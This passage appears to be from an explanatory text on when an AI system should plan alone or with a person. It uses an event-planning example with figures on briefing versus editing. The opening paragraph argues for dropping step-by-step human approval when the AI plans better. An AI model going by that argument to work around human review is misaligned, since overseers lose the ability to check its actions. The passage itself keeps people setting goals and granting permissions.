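If the AI is the stronger planner, the negative synergy in both meta-analyses is a reason to let it plan alone. This saves the person time and keeps them from spoiling sound plans. Approving each step is also a weak safeguard when reviewers get tired, as AMBIPOM's participants did. In the study by Kotalwar and colleagues, even the best-organised teams were not clearly better than a single agent.

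An AI that works alone in an experiment has usually had help from researchers, who chose its goal, gave it the relevant facts and decided what would count as success. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces this division of labour to the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider, who in 1960 expected people to set goals, choose criteria and judge results while computers did the routine work. AI systems now do much more than routine work, but somebody still has to decide what goals they should serve.

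People also have local knowledge. Suppose 12 of the assistant's 20 faulty plans fail because it lacks a fact that only the host knows, such as who uses a wheelchair. If she supplies those facts at the start and then leaves the drafts alone, 92 of the 100 plans will be right, compared with 80 when the assistant works alone and 72 when she edits everything. Her knowledge will add less if the assistant can read her guest list and old messages, but the assistant will still need her permission to sign for a venue, even if it is better at choosing one.

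An experiment could separate what she knows from what she adds by planning. Researchers would test the AI alone twice, once with only her opening request (80 in the example) and once with everything she can tell it beforehand (92). If planning together also gave 92, a good briefing would work as well as a joint plan. But she can brief the AI only on what she thinks of at the time, and in the workshop example she remembered the two wheelchair users only after the assistant had shown her both venues.
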